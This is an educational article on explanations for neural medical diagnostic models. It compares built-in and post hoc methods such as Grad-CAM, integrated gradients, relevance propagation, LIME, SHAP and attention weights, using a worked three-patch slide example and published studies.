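# Built-in and after-the-fact explanations of neural diagnostic models

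## What it means for an explanation to be built in or added afterwards

A neural diagnostic model is a program that uses medical data, such as a chest X-ray, a stained tissue slide or a hospital record, to estimate how likely it is that a patient has a disease. Developers give it thousands of cases whose diagnosis they already know, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, often millions of them, until its estimates match the known answers. The finished model may be very accurate, but a person can't tell from those numbers why it produced a particular estimate. An explanation is an additional output meant to show what the estimate is based on, such as colours laid over the scan, a list of findings, a similar past case, or a sentence or two of text.

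Accuracy figures alone do not show what a model relies on. The radiology review *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026) describes how some networks that detect pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) rely on the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. Such a network does well on a hospital's old images but may fail on patients who have no drain yet and still need the diagnosis. Explanations are one way to catch this problem. An explanation can be part of the computation that produces the diagnosis, or a separate procedure can produce it after training.

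### From image to probability

Most diagnostic networks take a grid of pixels or a list of record entries as input. Successive layers turn this input into features, which are numbers summarising patterns that helped to separate the diagnoses during training. The final part, the classifier, combines the features into a logit for each diagnosis, a raw score that can be any positive or negative number. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the fixed formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) then converts the logit z into a probability p. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and larger logits give probabilities closer to 1.

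An explanation can come from any point along this path. At the input, one can cover part of the image, rerun the model and record how much the probability changes. Among the features, some designs compute quantities that people can interpret, such as a weight for each region, a score for a named finding or a similarity to a stored example. At the classifier, the logit may be a sum whose terms one can list. An explanation can also come from outside the path, by training a second, simpler model to imitate the first.

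A digitised tissue slide is usually too large to process at once, so developers cut it into patches, often thousands of them. The pathologist's label, such as "cancer", applies to the whole slide and does not show where the cancer is. Training a model on collections of patches, with one label per collection, is called multiple instance learning (MIL). The model must combine all the patches into one logit, often by taking a weighted average in which a learned attention weight sets how much each patch counts.

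An invented slide with three patches illustrates the arithmetic. Each patch has a single feature, and the logit is twice the weighted sum.

| Patch | Content | Feature | Attention weight | Contribution to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Tumour | 3 | 0.45 | 2.7 |
| B | Benign tissue that counts against cancer | −2 | 0.45 | −1.8 |
| C | Uninformative tissue | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |

The logit is 2 × (0.45 × 3 + 0.45 × (−2) + 0.10 × 0) = 0.9, which gives a probability of cancer of about 0.71. If a patch is removed, the model rescales the remaining weights so that they again sum to 1. Without B, the weight of A rises to about 0.82 and that of C to 0.18, so the logit becomes 4.9 and the probability 0.99. A heatmap colours each region of an image by its importance. A heatmap of the attention weights would show A and B in the same colour, although A raises the cancer score and B lowers it.

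### Two labels and their history

An intrinsic explanation, also called ante hoc or self-explaining, comes from quantities the model itself uses to reach its prediction. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure applied to the model after training. On the three-patch slide, the attention weights are an intrinsic explanation, while the finding that the probability jumps when patch B is removed is a post hoc one.

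People wanted explanations from diagnostic programs before deep learning. MYCIN, a rule-based program of the late 1970s, helped doctors diagnose infections. Holzinger, Biemann and colleagues (2017) point out in *What do we need to build explainable AI systems* that early symbolic systems reasoned by logical steps over readable symbols and could supply a trace of those steps as the basis for an explanation. With such a trace, the explanation and the reasoning were more or less the same thing, which was no longer true of neural networks. In *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification*, Patrício, Neves and Teixeira (2022) date the term "explainable AI" to 2004. The subject became prominent once deep learning dominated the field and the American defence research agency DARPA started a programme on it (in 2015 by their account, in 2017 by others').

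In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which concerns what else people can learn from it, and he added that the division was not absolute. A year later, Holzinger and colleagues brought the terms "ante-hoc" and "post-hoc", Latin for "before this" and "after this", to medical AI. Their typical ante-hoc systems were linear regression, decision trees and fuzzy rules, which a person can follow from start to finish if they are small enough. Later authors extended the term "ante-hoc" to deep networks with one readable component, which caused a good part of the present confusion. The term also gained moral weight because the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin had argued that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable from the start.

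In practice, most studies add explanations afterwards. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies of radiological cancer imaging published from 2017 to 2024. It classed 305 (82.2%) as post hoc, 45 (12.1%) as hybrids of the two approaches and 21 (5.7%) as intrinsic. The last figure overstates the use of intrinsic deep learning, because only 9 of the 21 obtained their explanations by constraining the structure of a deep network; most of the rest used simpler tools such as sparse linear models or written rules. The review also grouped studies by type of model, and only 7 (1.9%) fell in the group of designs built on named clinical concepts, stored prototypes or explicit causal mechanisms. It excluded histopathology, so these figures don't cover tissue slides.

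### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is easily confused with its plausibility. Faithfulness is the degree to which the explanation reflects what the model's output actually depends on. Plausibility is the degree to which it looks right to a human expert. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is about language models, but its distinctions also apply to medicine. Jacovi and Goldberg warned that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the person who relies on it mistakes it for the model's real reasoning.

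The pneumothorax network's prediction depends on the chest drain, so a heatmap that highlights the drain is faithful but implausible. A radiologist would immediately raise a useful objection to it, but would not object to a heatmap that highlighted the edge of the collapsed lung, even though the prediction still depended on the drain.

In one study of brain tumours, the plausibility and faithfulness of heatmaps did not improve together. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, trained two versions of one network to distinguish three tumour types on 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients. One version was trained in the ordinary way, and the other with an additional term that favoured heatmaps that stay consistent when the image is flipped or cropped. The added term made the heatmaps more plausible,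 as their hottest point fell inside the tumour outline in 36.02% of images, up from 27.24%.

The researchers then ran three perturbation tests, which remove or restore the regions that an explanation ranks as important and measure how the prediction changes. The results disagreed. Restoring pixels in order of importance favoured the new version (0.78 against 0.73, where higher is better), deleting them favoured the old one (0.36 against 0.41, where lower is better), and removing whole regions gave 0.57 for both. Earlier work had already shown that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from non-tumour information, such as the choice of slice and the anatomy visible in it. For pituitary tumours, both versions were right more than 94% of the time, but the hottest point was on the tumour in fewer than 13% of images. The experiment used one dataset and one random seed, and it does not prove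 that the network ignored the tumours. But anyone judging the new heatmaps by eye would have reported an improvement that the perturbation tests did not consistently support.

Human judgement is nonetheless the usual check on an explanation. Of the 371 studies that Fotopoulos and colleagues reviewed, 193 reported some validation of their explanations. In 104 of these, experts or users judged the explanations. Only 10 relied on quantitative metrics, most of which measured the quality of the predictions rather than the explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot establish whether an explanation is faithful to the model, because a person who already knew what the model relied on would not need the explanation.

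### Three questions instead of two labels

The labels "intrinsic" and "post hoc" are used too loosely to establish whether an explanation is faithful or merely plausible. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, found authors using "ante-hoc" for transparent models, for systems in which one model produces both the prediction and the explanation, and for models whose form obeys the constraints of a domain. A model can have one of these properties without the others.

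Attention maps have been classed as both built-in and post hoc explanations, so the label is of little help in deciding whether to believe them. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists attention-based networks among the self-explaining ones, and *Interpretable machine learning for dementia* (Martin, Townend and colleagues, 2023) allows that transformers, which are built around attention, can count as interpretable for the same reason. Fotopoulos and colleagues give attention maps as an example of explainability inherent in a design, but also list attention heatmaps among post hoc visualisations.

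Three questions sort the methods better:

1. Was the explanation learned with the model?
2. Does the prediction pass through it?
3. Is the prediction a simple, known function of it, so that a reader could recompute the one from the other?

| Explanation | Learned with the model? | Prediction passes through it? | Prediction a simple function of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap made by covering regions and rerunning the model | No | No | No |
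| Side branch that names findings | Yes | No | No |
| Attention weights | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| List of contributions (2.7, −1.8 and 0 on the slide) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An explanation can be built into a network as a side branch that doesn't contribute directly to the diagnosis. Suppose a network computes two outputs from the same features, a description of a lung nodule's margin and shape and a probability of cancer. Developers train the two together, so the description is part of the model in the ordinary sense, but deleting its branch after training would leave every diagnosis unchanged. *Ante-Hoc Methods for Interpretable Deep Models* (Di Marino, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2025) calls interpretability "weak" when the readable component affects the output only indirectly, for instance by shaping the training objective, and "strong" when it contributes directly to the output. The survey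 counts both kinds as ante hoc. Under the stricter definition of an intrinsic explanation, as something read from quantities the model uses, only the strong kind qualifies.

Attention weights are strong in this sense because they are learned with the model and the prediction runs through them. But the prediction often cannot be recomputed from them. On the three-patch slide, the weights are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the logit of 0.9 cannot be calculated from these without the features. If the feature of B changes from −2 to +2 and the weights stay the same, the logit rises from 0.9 to 4.5 and the probability from 0.71 to 0.99, but the attention heatmap does not change. The list of contributions avoids this problem because its terms add up to the logit. In a real model, a patch may have hundreds of features and the classifier may contain further layers, so such a list is available only if the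 model is designed to provide it. Jacovi and Goldberg used attention as their example when they warned that claims of inherent interpretability need to be verified, and they wanted built-in and after-the-fact explanations to face the same tests.

A post hoc explanation can be exact. Many X-ray networks divide the image into a coarse grid, average each feature over all the cells, and take a weighted sum of the averages as the score. Taking the weighted sum in each cell first and then averaging over the cells gives the same result. The weighted sums form a picture called a class activation map, and its average equals the score, apart from a constant. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, stress that such a map is an exact rearrangement of the class score. Nobody has to plan for the map during training, yet it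 allows the score to be recomputed, which attention weights often do not. However, the map is exact only for the grid cells, each of which draws on a wide area of the original image, and it is no longer exact if the software drops the negative values before display, as a common variant called Grad-CAM does.

An exact account of a score also doesn't show whether the score is right. Chapagai and colleagues tested whether findings were more likely to be correct when the heatmap was concentrated on the chest, a rough measure of plausibility. At the hospital that supplied the training images, this measure separated one network's correct findings from its false alarms no better than chance (an AUC of 0.484, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The distance between the model's logit and its decision threshold separated them better (0.646). At two hospitals in Hanoi, the heatmap measure did better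 than chance (0.618) but still worse than that distance (0.685).

Sokol and Vogt conclude more generally that the source of an explanation matters more than when it is produced. A separate algorithm usually generates a counterfactual, which is a small change to the input that flips the diagnosis. The counterfactual is still true of the model, because the model's diagnosis does flip when it is given the changed input. It is only a partial explanation, since it describes one patient and one change.

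Even when the answer to all three questions is yes, something remains unexplained. Lipton observed that a deep decision tree or a linear model with very many inputs can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, and Sokol and Vogt describe a short, transparent linear formula whose inputs are unreadable features. Similarly, the slide's contributions fully explain how 3, −2 and 0 became a probability of 0.71, but they don't explain why the layers below assigned a 3 to patch A. That score might reflect the shape of the cell nuclei or the colour of the stain.

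## Explaining a finished model: gradients, perturbations and surrogate models

The list of contributions for the three-patch slide goes back only as far as the features, and most networks do not provide such a list. Post hoc methods try to fill both gaps without changing the model. Some work backwards through the network's layers, from the diagnosis towards the pixels. Others alter the input many times and record how the output changes, without looking inside the network. All the methods below produce a number for each pixel, region or record entry, but they define importance differently, so their numbers can differ for the same patient.

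### Grad-CAM and integrated gradients

A gradient is the rate at which an output changes when one input changes slightly. Training relies on gradients, so standard software computes them quickly. If the attention weights on the slide stay fixed, the gradient of the logit is 2 × 0.45 = 0.9 for the feature of patch A, 0.9 for B and 0.2 for C. A map of these gradients would colour A and B alike, as the attention heatmap did. A gradient describes how the logit would respond to a further change in a feature, not how much the feature's present value has added to or subtracted from the logit.

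Grad-CAM combines gradients with the features themselves. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which slide small pattern detectors across an image. The last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, each a coarse grid that records where one pattern occurs and how strongly. Write A^k_ij for the value of map k in cell (i, j), y for the logit of the diagnosis and Z for the number of cells. Grad-CAM first gives each map a weight, which is the average gradient over its cells:

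α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y/∂A^k_ij

It then adds up the weighted maps and replaces negative totals with zero:

heatmap = max(0, Σ_k α_k A^k)

Finally, the software enlarges this grid to the size of the image. The grid had 14 × 14 cells in two common networks of the time. The calculation takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

Averaging the gradients and removing negative values both discard information. Suppose the three patches were three cells of a single feature map. The average gradient would be (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.67, and multiplying it by the features 3, −2 and 0 would give 2, −1.33 and 0. Removing the negative value would leave a heatmap of 2, 0 and 0, so patch B, the evidence against cancer, would not appear. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe a variant called HiResCAM that skips the averaging and multiplies each cell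 by its own gradient. If it kept the negative values, it would return 2.7, −1.8 and 0, the contributions that make up the logit.

Gradients also fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason that the output is 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline x′ that represents the absence of information, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input x. It accumulates the gradient along the way:

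IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. In general, the values for all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations usually bring the sum within 5% of that difference. They also applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease. In the retinal image they show, the rims of the lesions counted towards the predicted grade and the interiors counted against it.

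The choice of baseline can matter a great deal in medicine. Air is dark on a chest X-ray, so a black baseline resembles a pneumothorax more than missing information. The formula multiplies by x_i − x′_i, which is zero for a black pixel, so the trapped air could get no importance even if the network relied on it heavily.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Relevance propagation treats the model's score as a quantity to hand back through the network without loss. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start by giving the output neuron a relevance equal to the score. Each neuron k then divides its relevance R_k among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

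R_(i←k) = R_k × a_i w_ik / Σ_h a_h w_hk

Here a_i is the output of neuron i and w_ik is the weight of its connection to k. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the shares it receives, and the procedure repeats until it reaches the pixels. On the slide, the output neuron has a relevance of 0.9, and its inputs from the patches are 2.7, −1.8 and 0. These inputs are 3, −2 and 0 times their total of 0.9, so the patches receive relevances of 2.7, −1.8 and 0. In a full network, the calculation would continue inside patch A, towards the pixels that produced its feature value of 3.

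The division becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. A common remedy is to add a small constant, ε, to the size of the denominator. With ε = 0.1, the slide's denominator grows from 0.9 to 1.0 and the shares shrink to 2.43 and −1.62. They add up to 0.81, so a tenth of the relevance is lost. Practitioners often use different rules in different layers. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies relevance propagation to tissue slides, sets ε to 1 in the classifier and uses another rule in the convolutional layers. Its heatmaps show evidence for a class in red and evidence against it in blue.

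An explanation can preserve the total and still be wrong. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that divides the score according to the absolute size of each contribution. On the three-patch slide, it would give A 0.54, B 0.36 and C 0. These values add up to 0.9, yet the rule wrongly counts B as evidence for cancer. Bach and colleagues therefore define the method as a set of constraints that several algorithms can satisfy. Sundararajan and colleagues object that relevance also depends on a network's internal structure. They construct two networks that give the same output for every input but receive different relevance values.

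### LIME

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, does not need access to the layers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a simple model, called a surrogate, to the network's behaviour around one case. For an image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the image into superpixels, which are connected areas of similar pixels.
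2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out.
3. Run the network on every copy.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the network's output from the list of superpixels left visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.

The coefficients of the linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

Σ_z π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

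where f is the network, z is an altered copy, π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original, and Ω(g) penalises complicated surrogates. In practice, the penalty is a limit on how many superpixels the explanation may use.

The three-patch slide is small enough to try every selection of patches. When a patch is missing, the remaining attention weights again rescale to sum to 1. An empty slide has no patches to average, so the calculation below sets its logit to 0.

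| Patches kept | None | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 6 | −4 | 0 | 1 | 4.91 | −3.27 | 0.9 |

A linear fit that weights all eight selections equally gives coefficients of 5.02 for A, −4.07 for B and −0.12 for C, plus a constant of 0.28. For the complete slide it predicts a logit of 1.11, while the network's logit is 0.9. The two differ because no linear formula can reproduce the rescaling of the weights. A different π would change the coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a network may be so nonlinear near a case that no linear surrogate is faithful there. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the network's outputs on the altered copies and showing the result to the user.

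LIME can be applied to any model, but it takes time to compute because it needs a separate prediction for every altered copy of the input. In 2016, explaining one prediction by a large image network took about ten minutes, though hardware has improved since.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among players who contributed unequally. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to models under the name SHAP. The inputs are the players and the model's output is the winnings. If v(S) is the output when only the inputs in the set S are present, and M is the number of inputs, then input i receives

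φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The fractions look complicated, but they amount to a simple average: add the inputs one at a time in every possible order, write down how much each one changes the output when it arrives, and take the mean. Three patches have six orders.

| Order of arrival | Change from A | Change from B | Change from C |
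|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | −5 | −0.10 |
| A, C, B | 6 | −4.01 | −1.09 |
| B, A, C | 5 | −4 | −0.10 |
| B, C, A | 4.17 | −4 | 0.73 |
| C, A, B | 4.91 | −4.01 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 4.17 | −3.27 | 0 |
| **Average** | **5.04** | **−4.05** | **−0.09** |

Every row adds up to 0.9, and so do the averages. Patch C has a feature of 0, but its value is slightly negative because it takes attention weight from the other patches. Adding C lowers the logit by 1.09 when only A is present and raises it by 0.73 when only B is present.

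Lundberg and Lee showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores sum to the model's output, an absent input scores zero, and an input's score never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. These properties do not determine how to represent an absent input. Leaving a patch out of a slide is easy, but an X-ray network needs a complete image and a records model needs a value in every field. SHAP averages the model's output over the values the missing inputs might have had. In practice, the software often draws these values from other patients as if the inputs were independent. The resulting record may combine a four-year-old's age with another patient's history of prostate cancer, and the network's output for such a record means little.

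An exact calculation requires 2^M combinations, more than a million for 20 regions. The most general version, Kernel SHAP, therefore samples combinations and fits a linear model as LIME does, but with weights that recover the Shapley values:

π(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With three patches, the weight is 1/3 for each of the six partial selections and infinite for the empty and complete slides. The fit therefore differs from the LIME calculation above only in having to match both ends exactly, which moves the coefficients from 5.02, −4.07 and −0.12 to the Shapley values.

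The requirements of the methods differ more than their outputs suggest:

| Method | Needs from the model | Cost of one explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and their gradients | One forward and part of a backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients at the input, and a baseline | Usually 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| Relevance propagation | All weights and neuron outputs, and a rule for each type of layer | About one forward and one backward pass |
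| LIME | Predictions only | One prediction per altered copy, often thousands |
| Kernel SHAP | Predictions only, and replacement values | Many sampled combinations; 2^M for an exact answer |

### Heatmaps that survive the loss of the model

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some widely used heatmaps hardly depended on the network they were meant to explain. The researchers took trained image networks and replaced the learned weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output, and recomputed the heatmaps after each step. Randomising the weights destroys what a network has learned, so an explanation of that learning should change.

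Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's layers were randomized. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, did not change, and neither did its combination with Grad-CAM. With integrated gradients, the signs of the values became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the top layers were random, but a person could still make out the photographed bird in the resulting picture. This is because the formula multiplies by the input, which keeps the input's outline visible whatever the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that a simple edge detector, which involves no trained model, produces strikingly similar pictures.

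They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of their training labels but did no better than chance on new images. Their integrated-gradients maps still showed the shape of the object, and the researchers warned that an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations. The medical equivalent would be a convincing heatmap from a network trained on randomly assigned diagnoses.

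*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that whether a method passes the weight test depends on the images. Guided Backpropagation passed on pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, because it highlighted the relevant object and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. A method that fails on one set of images may therefore still carry information about the model on another.

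Repeats from 2025 and 2026 also give mixed results. *FedXCrop* (2026) tested a network for crop disease on 40 images. Randomising the classifier lowered the rank correlation between the new and original Grad-CAM maps to 0.39, and extending the randomisation to the middle layers lowered it to below 0.2. SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, still had a correlation of 0.75 after the first step and 0.81 after the next. It also hit the diseased spots on the leaves more often than Grad-CAM did, so choosing between the methods by that measure of plausibility would favour the one that depended less on what the classifier had learned.

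Medical repeats of the randomisation check show how much the choice of similarity measure matters. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised an image network that has a built-in importance map. The old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means identical up to scale, which suggests almost no change. But the top tenth of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Smooth maps without negative values tend to have high cosine similarity whichever regions they highlight. *LAYER* (2025), a study of low back pain, reports that the average size of its importance scores dropped significantly after randomisation. This shows some dependence on the learned weights, although scores can shrink without changing their pattern. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applied the check to new variants of relevance propagation but treated it only as a complementary test,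 citing published criticism of randomising from the top down.

Sarpong and Commey note that passing the check is necessary but not sufficient, because a heatmap can depend on the weights and still misrepresent how the network uses them.

### Heatmaps compared with radiologists' outlines

Another way to test a heatmap is to compare it with the area an expert marked as diseased. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, did this for 11 networks and five post hoc methods, including Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP. Two of their three datasets were chest X-rays, one for COVID-19 and one for pneumothorax. They trained every network with three random seeds.

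In most comparisons, smaller networks placed their heatmaps as well as larger ones did, or better. Training a network first on a large separate image collection usually improved its predictions and made its heatmaps depend more on the learned weights, but it did not consistently move the heatmaps onto the disease. Some networks predicted well even though almost none of the importance fell inside the expert's outline.

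This failure is partly due to the small size of the target. The average pneumothorax outline covered 709 pixels, or 1.4% of the image, so a random map would score close to zero. The study tested several network families, including ResNet. At the image size used, the last grid of a standard ResNet has 7 × 7 cells of 1,024 pixels each. A single Grad-CAM cell is therefore larger than the average outline, and even a perfectly placed heatmap would extend beyond it.

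A heatmap may fall outside an expert's outline of the disease because the method misrepresented the network, or because the network really depends on something outside the outline, such as a chest drain. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred mathematical requirements to empirical tests because they found no test that could separate a faulty explanation from a faulty model. Agreement with the outline measures only plausibility, but a low score does show that the heatmap is unsuitable for pointing a radiologist to the disease.

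### Several answers for one patient

A clinician who runs two explanation methods on the same scan may get different explanations. *qZACH-ViT* shows this for a single prediction on a retinal scan. Gradient methods and methods that cover parts of the image emphasised a narrow lower region, while Grad-CAM and the network's built-in map were spread more widely. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

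Disagreement does not always mean that one method has made an error. The three-patch slide has only three inputs and a completely known formula, and the methods still disagree:

| Method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients from features of 0 | 2.7 | −1.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | 2.7 | −1.8 | 0 | 0.9 |
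| LIME with equal weights | 5.02 | −4.07 | −0.12 | 0.83, plus a constant of 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 5.04 | −4.05 | −0.09 | 0.9 |

Integrated gradients, with the attention weights held fixed, divides the complete slide's logit among the patches. The Shapley values measure how the logit changes as patches are added or removed and the weights adjust. Both sets of values are exact and add up to 0.9, but an importance of 2.7 for A and an importance of 5.04 measure different things. The Grad-CAM row differs because it leaves out all evidence against cancer.

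Mathematics sometimes doesn't settle which attribution method to prefer. Sundararajan and colleagues consider an output equal to the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 for both and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because only that input limits the result. Shapley values give each input half, because neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. A heatmap is therefore hard for a clinician to interpret unless it comes with the name of the method, the baseline and the treatment of missing inputs.

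### Must a post hoc explanation sometimes be wrong?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that any separate explanation simpler than the model must differ from it somewhere, whatever method produced it. If an explanation matched the model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. A surrogate that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about it in the other 10%, and a user who cannot tell which cases those are cannot rely on the surrogate for any individual case.

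Even a surrogate that makes the same predictions as the original model can reach them by different means. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses only age and criminal record to predict whether someone will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the American data she discusses, so a surrogate that uses race could imitate the model well. Its explanation would then attribute the prediction about a defendant to race, although the model never used it.

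The inventors of post hoc methods accept much of Rudin's premise. Ribeiro and colleagues write that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, and Lundberg and Lee define an explanation as an interpretable approximation. But an incomplete statement can still be true. "Without patch B, the probability of cancer rises from 0.71 to 0.99" is true of the network, although it leaves out nearly everything about it. Likewise, the Shapley values reproduce the logit of this slide exactly, although many other networks would yield the same three numbers. Rudin's argument holds against a surrogate meant to replace the model for all patients, but it does not refute a claim about one patient and one specified change, such as a counterfactual.

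Users can often see where the surrogate fails, contrary to what the 90% example assumes, because anyone with access to both models can run them on the same patient and compare the outputs, as with the 1.11 and 0.9 on the slide. It is harder to establish whether the surrogate depends on the same inputs as the original model. A test that changed only the recorded race, and not age or criminal record, would have shown that the arrest model did not respond to race. Perturbation methods can make such isolated changes, but this creates unusual inputs. SHAP's original definition instead estimates missing inputs from the ones that are present, so an input the model ignores can receive credit because it is correlated with one the model uses. This is the error Rudin describes. The version of SHAP that treats inputs as independent avoids this error but can create impossible patients.

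Rudin's objection to heatmaps is harder to answer. A heatmap shows where the important pixels are but not how the network uses them. She reproduces two nearly identical heatmaps for one photograph, one explaining the possible label "Siberian husky" and the other "flute". Similarly, a heatmap over the edge of a lung doesn't show whether the network responded to the collapsed lung or to a tube crossing the same spot. Defending partial explanations therefore depends on claiming no more than the calculation supports, but a coloured overlay comes with no explicit claim. Rudin proposes calling such outputs summaries of predictions or trends, which would at least discourage readers from mistaking them for the model's reasoning.

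### Checking models that are already in use

Post hoc methods are widely used mainly because, as Patrício and colleagues note, developers can apply them to almost any network without redesigning it. The class activation maps that preceded Grad-CAM required a particular final layer, so developers had to rebuild and retrain networks that lacked it. LIME and Kernel SHAP need only predictions, so a hospital could use them to examine a commercial product without seeing its weights, provided that the licence and the software let it submit altered images. Retraining would not help a hospital investigate a past diagnosis, because a new network with a built-in explanation can explain only its own output, not that of the network it replaced.

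An explanation can expose a shortcut even if it makes only a narrow claim about the model. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, and asked whether they trusted the model. Ten students said they did. After the students saw LIME explanations that highlighted the snow, only three still trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. The researchers had planted the shortcut and knew that it would appear as a distinct region, so the experiment shows what explanations can reveal under favourable conditions. Sundararajan and colleagues found an accidental fault when they applied integrated gradients to a network that analyses molecules. Atoms with different neighbours received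 identical importance, which led them to a flaw in how the network combined information about atoms and their bonds.

Hospital markers on X-rays can act as a shortcut for a model, like the snow. If one hospital treats sicker patients, the letters it prints in the corner of its images help to predict disease without being a sign of it. A heatmap can draw attention to such a marker because the marker occupies a small, recognisable area. Shortcuts that affect the whole image are harder to find. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of superpixels can explain. A scanner that makes all its images slightly brighter would be equally hard to explain this way. If a heatmap highlights a marker, a developer can test whether the model relies on it by covering the marker, rerunning the model and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

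## Attention weights as explanations

A model that uses attention computes attention weights every time it makes a diagnosis, so they can be shown as a heatmap without covering parts of the image, rerunning the model or building a surrogate model. This has made attention maps a common way to explain models that analyze whole tissue slides. What the weights can reveal depends on how the model computes them and how it then uses them.

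### From patches to weights

Early models that learned from slide-level labels combined their patches by a fixed rule. Some scored every patch separately and took the highest score or the mean. These models could point to high-scoring patches, but the patch scores were often inaccurate, since no patch came with a label of its own. Others pooled the patches' features and classified the result, which tended to predict the slide's label better but gave no score to any single patch. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, kept the pooled features and replaced the fixed rule with a weighted average whose weights the model learns:

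1. A network turns each patch k into a list of features, h_k, called its embedding.
2. A small second network turns the embedding into one raw score, s_k = wᵀ tanh(V h_k). The learned matrix V mixes the features, the function tanh squeezes each result to between −1 and 1, and the learned list w adds the results up.
3. A softmax turns the raw scores into positive weights that sum to 1: a_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j).
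4. The model takes the weighted average of the embeddings, z = Σ_k a_k h_k.
5. The classifier turns z into the probability of the diagnosis.

Training adjusts all these parts together and needs only the slide's label. The function tanh is almost a straight line for inputs between −1 and 1, and Ilse and colleagues were concerned that this would limit the patterns the raw score could express. Their gated form therefore adds a second branch. Its sigmoid function produces numbers between 0 and 1, which multiply the tanh results one by one:

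s_k = wᵀ [tanh(V h_k) ⊙ sigmoid(U h_k)]

Here U is another learned matrix, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. This gate affects only how much weight a patch receives, while the gates in the next section can remove a patch from the average.

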